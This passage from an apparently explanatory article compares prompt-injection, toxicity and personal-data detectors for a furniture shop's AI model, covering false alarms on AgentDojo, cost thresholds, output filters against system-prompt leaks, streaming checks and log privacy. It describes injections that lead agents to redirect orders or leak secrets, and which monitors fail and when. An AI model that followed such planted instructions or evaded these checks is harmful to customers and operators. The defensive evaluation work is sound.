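$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. If all three detectors checked every output at 1%, it would be 78%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 tasks without any attack, so every flag on the 339 results was a false alarm. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results, and 59.8% of the tasks had at least one flag. It gave its maximum score to a result that contained little more than the words "Password updated." The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the results, and 2.1% of the tasks had at least one flag. The tasks averaged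 only 3.5 results each, so longer tasks would be more likely to have a false alarm.

A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text poorly predicted its rate on agent tool results. Protect AI's model flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of those in a second benchmark. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other, but recall on one only weakly predicted recall on the other. An operator can therefore learn a lot about a detector's false alarms by replaying a few hundred harmless tasks.

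### Matching the action to the cost

The three categories need different thresholds because their errors have different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is bad, $C_m$ the cost of missing it and $C_f$ the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting makes sense when $p\,C_m$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_f$, or

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

The costs below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, for the furniture shop.

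| Bad item | Action | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Act if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that could change an order | Block | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Card number going to an outside model | Redact | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Insult aimed at the assistant | Block | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Insult aimed at the assistant | Log | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

A missed injection can do the most harm because the agent may send an email or redirect a delivery before anyone notices. Blocking is also the harshest response to a false alarm. Shire and Kim point out that a user may be able to rephrase a request that a model refuses, but a message blocked at the gateway never reaches the model.

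Even with these costs, the shop shouldn't block every message its injection detector flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only 0.9% of the flagged messages in the first example were attacks, which is below the 1% needed to justify blocking. The shop would do better to let the assistant read a flagged message but hold any change to an order until an employee confirms it. Most messages don't lead to an order change, so false alarms would interrupt people much less often.

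Redacting by mistake does much less harm, since it usually removes only an order number. The balance between missed data and false alarms can differ between settings, even for the same kind of data. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) prioritizes recall for bank support and recruitment, where missed personal data does more harm than a false alarm. For casual chats, which usually contain little personal data, it prioritizes a low false-positive rate.

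The shop normally only needs to log an insult aimed at the assistant, but it should alert a person at once to a threat against a courier. It should also block abuse written by its own assistant before a customer reads it.

### When an injection becomes a leak

Many injections are attempts to steal data, so a check on the assistant's output can catch an attack that the input check missed. If each check misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, only one attack in 100 gets past both. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) reports that researchers found web content could make xAI's Grok chatbot leak users' names, locations and chat histories.

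*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared checks at different points. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in an assistant's system prompt. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and revised them based on the replies. The attacker and the assistant both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a severe leak, meaning a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

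| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Input check with patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Instruction to rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |

The output filter was application code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. An attacker might persuade the model to reveal a secret, but the filter would still check the reply by comparing strings. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks with this filter. With all the other defences combined but no filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked a minor fragment.

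The zero is weak evidence that no secrets leaked, because the researchers used the same kind of string comparison to filter the replies and to score them. A secret in altered form would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak, a limit they acknowledge. They also measured only leaks, not how often the filter blocked harmless replies. A filter this strict could do that, for instance if the system prompt contains the shop's opening hours. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

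Even so, the filter's advantage over the input check makes sense. Attackers have endless ways to ask for a secret, but the operator knows exactly which strings must not come out. The list is short, and no legitimate reply needs anything on it. (Deep and colleagues' better suggestion is to keep passwords and keys out of the prompt altogether, so that the model has none to reveal.)

Personal data lacks these advantages because the operator often doesn't know in advance which names or addresses will appear, they can take many forms, and a good reply may need to include them. The shop could still use part of the method by comparing each reply with its customer records and blocking any email address or account number that belongs to another customer. This would work less well for names, which customers can share, and not at all for a description that identifies someone without giving a name, email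 address or account number.

### One model for several categories

Running three detectors on every message takes more computing power than running one, but the GLiNER Guard encoder classifies unsafe text and marks personal data in a single pass. On one A100 chip, the 147-million-parameter version handled up to 194 requests per second. At full load, half of the requests took longer than 480 milliseconds, while a request on its own took about 20. A million messages a day average fewer than 12 per second, so one chip would be enough unless traffic came in very sharp bursts.

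The table compares its accuracy at detecting unsafe text with that of two larger guard models.

| Model | Parameters | Average F1, five safety tests | F1, multilingual responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, compact | 147 million | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The small models do well for their size, but fall well behind on an assistant's responses in several languages. Minko and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a larger model, YuFeng-XGuard. Sending it 43% of multilingual prompts raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.77, and sending 62% raised F1 to 0.81, still below the 0.86 that YuFeng-XGuard reached by itself. An operator would save some computing power this way, but the savings would be limited because so many prompts are uncertain.

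The single model finds names and addresses, while separate rules find card numbers, phone numbers and other structured personal data. On synthetic Russian text, the compact version with its supporting software reached an F1 of 0.76 for names and 0.66 for addresses. Minko and colleagues also trained the model to recognise attacks, but their tests cover harmful requests and responses, not planted instructions, so a buyer would have to test it for prompt injection separately.

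A shared model can also make checking both input and output less useful. If the same weakness causes both checks to fail, the earlier figure of one attack in 100 could rise to one in ten. For example, Minko and colleagues trained the model on texts of at most 384 tokens. If the software cuts off a long email at that point, the model can't find an injection, an address or a threat in the rest. Shared mistakes do have one benefit, which is that overlapping false alarms interrupt fewer messages.

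### Streaming and long conversations

A detector that waits for the complete reply delays everything the user reads. Checking each sentence as it appears avoids this, but the checks can still add delay, depending on when they run. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for this delay. Its average reply has 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model waits for the result after each piece, the checks add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds.

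The software can instead check one piece while the model writes the next. If there are $N$ tokens in $M$ pieces, the model writes $v$ tokens per second and each check takes $D$ seconds, the added delay is

$$(M-1)\,\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N}{Mv}\right) + D$$

At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, each piece takes 100 milliseconds to write, so the checks keep up and add 36 milliseconds in total. At 500 tokens per second, the checks fall behind and add 276 milliseconds.

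*Predict, Don't React* (2026) considers a check after every token, which must finish before the next token reaches the user. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 99.2 milliseconds per token, and the 8-billion-parameter version took 9.8. A 36-millisecond check would keep up with the larger model but not the smaller one.

More checks also produce more false alarms, as with the segments of a long document. Sixteen independent checks at a false-positive rate of 1% would stop about 15% of harmless replies partway through, so an operator needs a stricter threshold for flagging each piece than for flagging a complete reply.

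Personal data can arrive in pieces. If the assistant is writing a card number, the software has to hold back the first digits until it can identify what they belong to. Known secrets are easier to handle. If the longest has 40 characters, holding back the latest 39 is enough to catch an exact match before any of it is sent. No fixed number of characters is enough for toxicity, because a later sentence can change the meaning of everything before it.

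Long conversations require a similar choice about how much of the history to scan. Scanning all of it after every message helps catch attacks that build up gradually, but the amount of text to process grows quickly. Forty messages of 200 tokens contain 8,000 tokens, but scanning the full history each time means processing 164,000. The detector could also flag the same harmless message on every turn, leaving the customer unable to continue. Scanning each new message together with the previous few is a reasonable compromise, though it misses attacks spread over more messages.

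### The log as a store of personal data

Even if the software only logs flagged messages, it creates a copy of each one. In the example with three detectors, it would log about 29,700 harmless messages a day, or 2.7 million over 90 days. The personal data detector would add the messages most likely to contain card numbers and addresses, so anyone who broke into the log would find the shop's most sensitive traffic in one place.

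Stored data can become a problem even when nobody meant to collect it. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) describes how xAI's coding tool could upload a user's entire folder to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded login keys, a password database and private documents. Elon Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI disabled the feature. A detector log that stores full prompts and tool results could also hold these kinds of files.

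The software can redact each message before logging it, though anything the personal data detector misses will stay readable. Redaction also makes false alarms harder to recognise, because a reviewer who sees only "[CARD]" can't tell whether it replaced an order number. The log could record the detector's score and the result of the Luhn check instead of the digits. Suspected injections are harder to shorten, since reviewers usually need to see the wording.

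This conflicts with David C's advice to keep enough of the traffic to investigate an attack, potentially all of it. The shop can reduce the conflict by limiting who can read the log and deleting each false alarm once a reviewer dismisses it. At a precision of 0.9%, these deletions would remove more than 99% of the injection detector's entries. Alarms that nobody has time to review would need an automatic deletion date.
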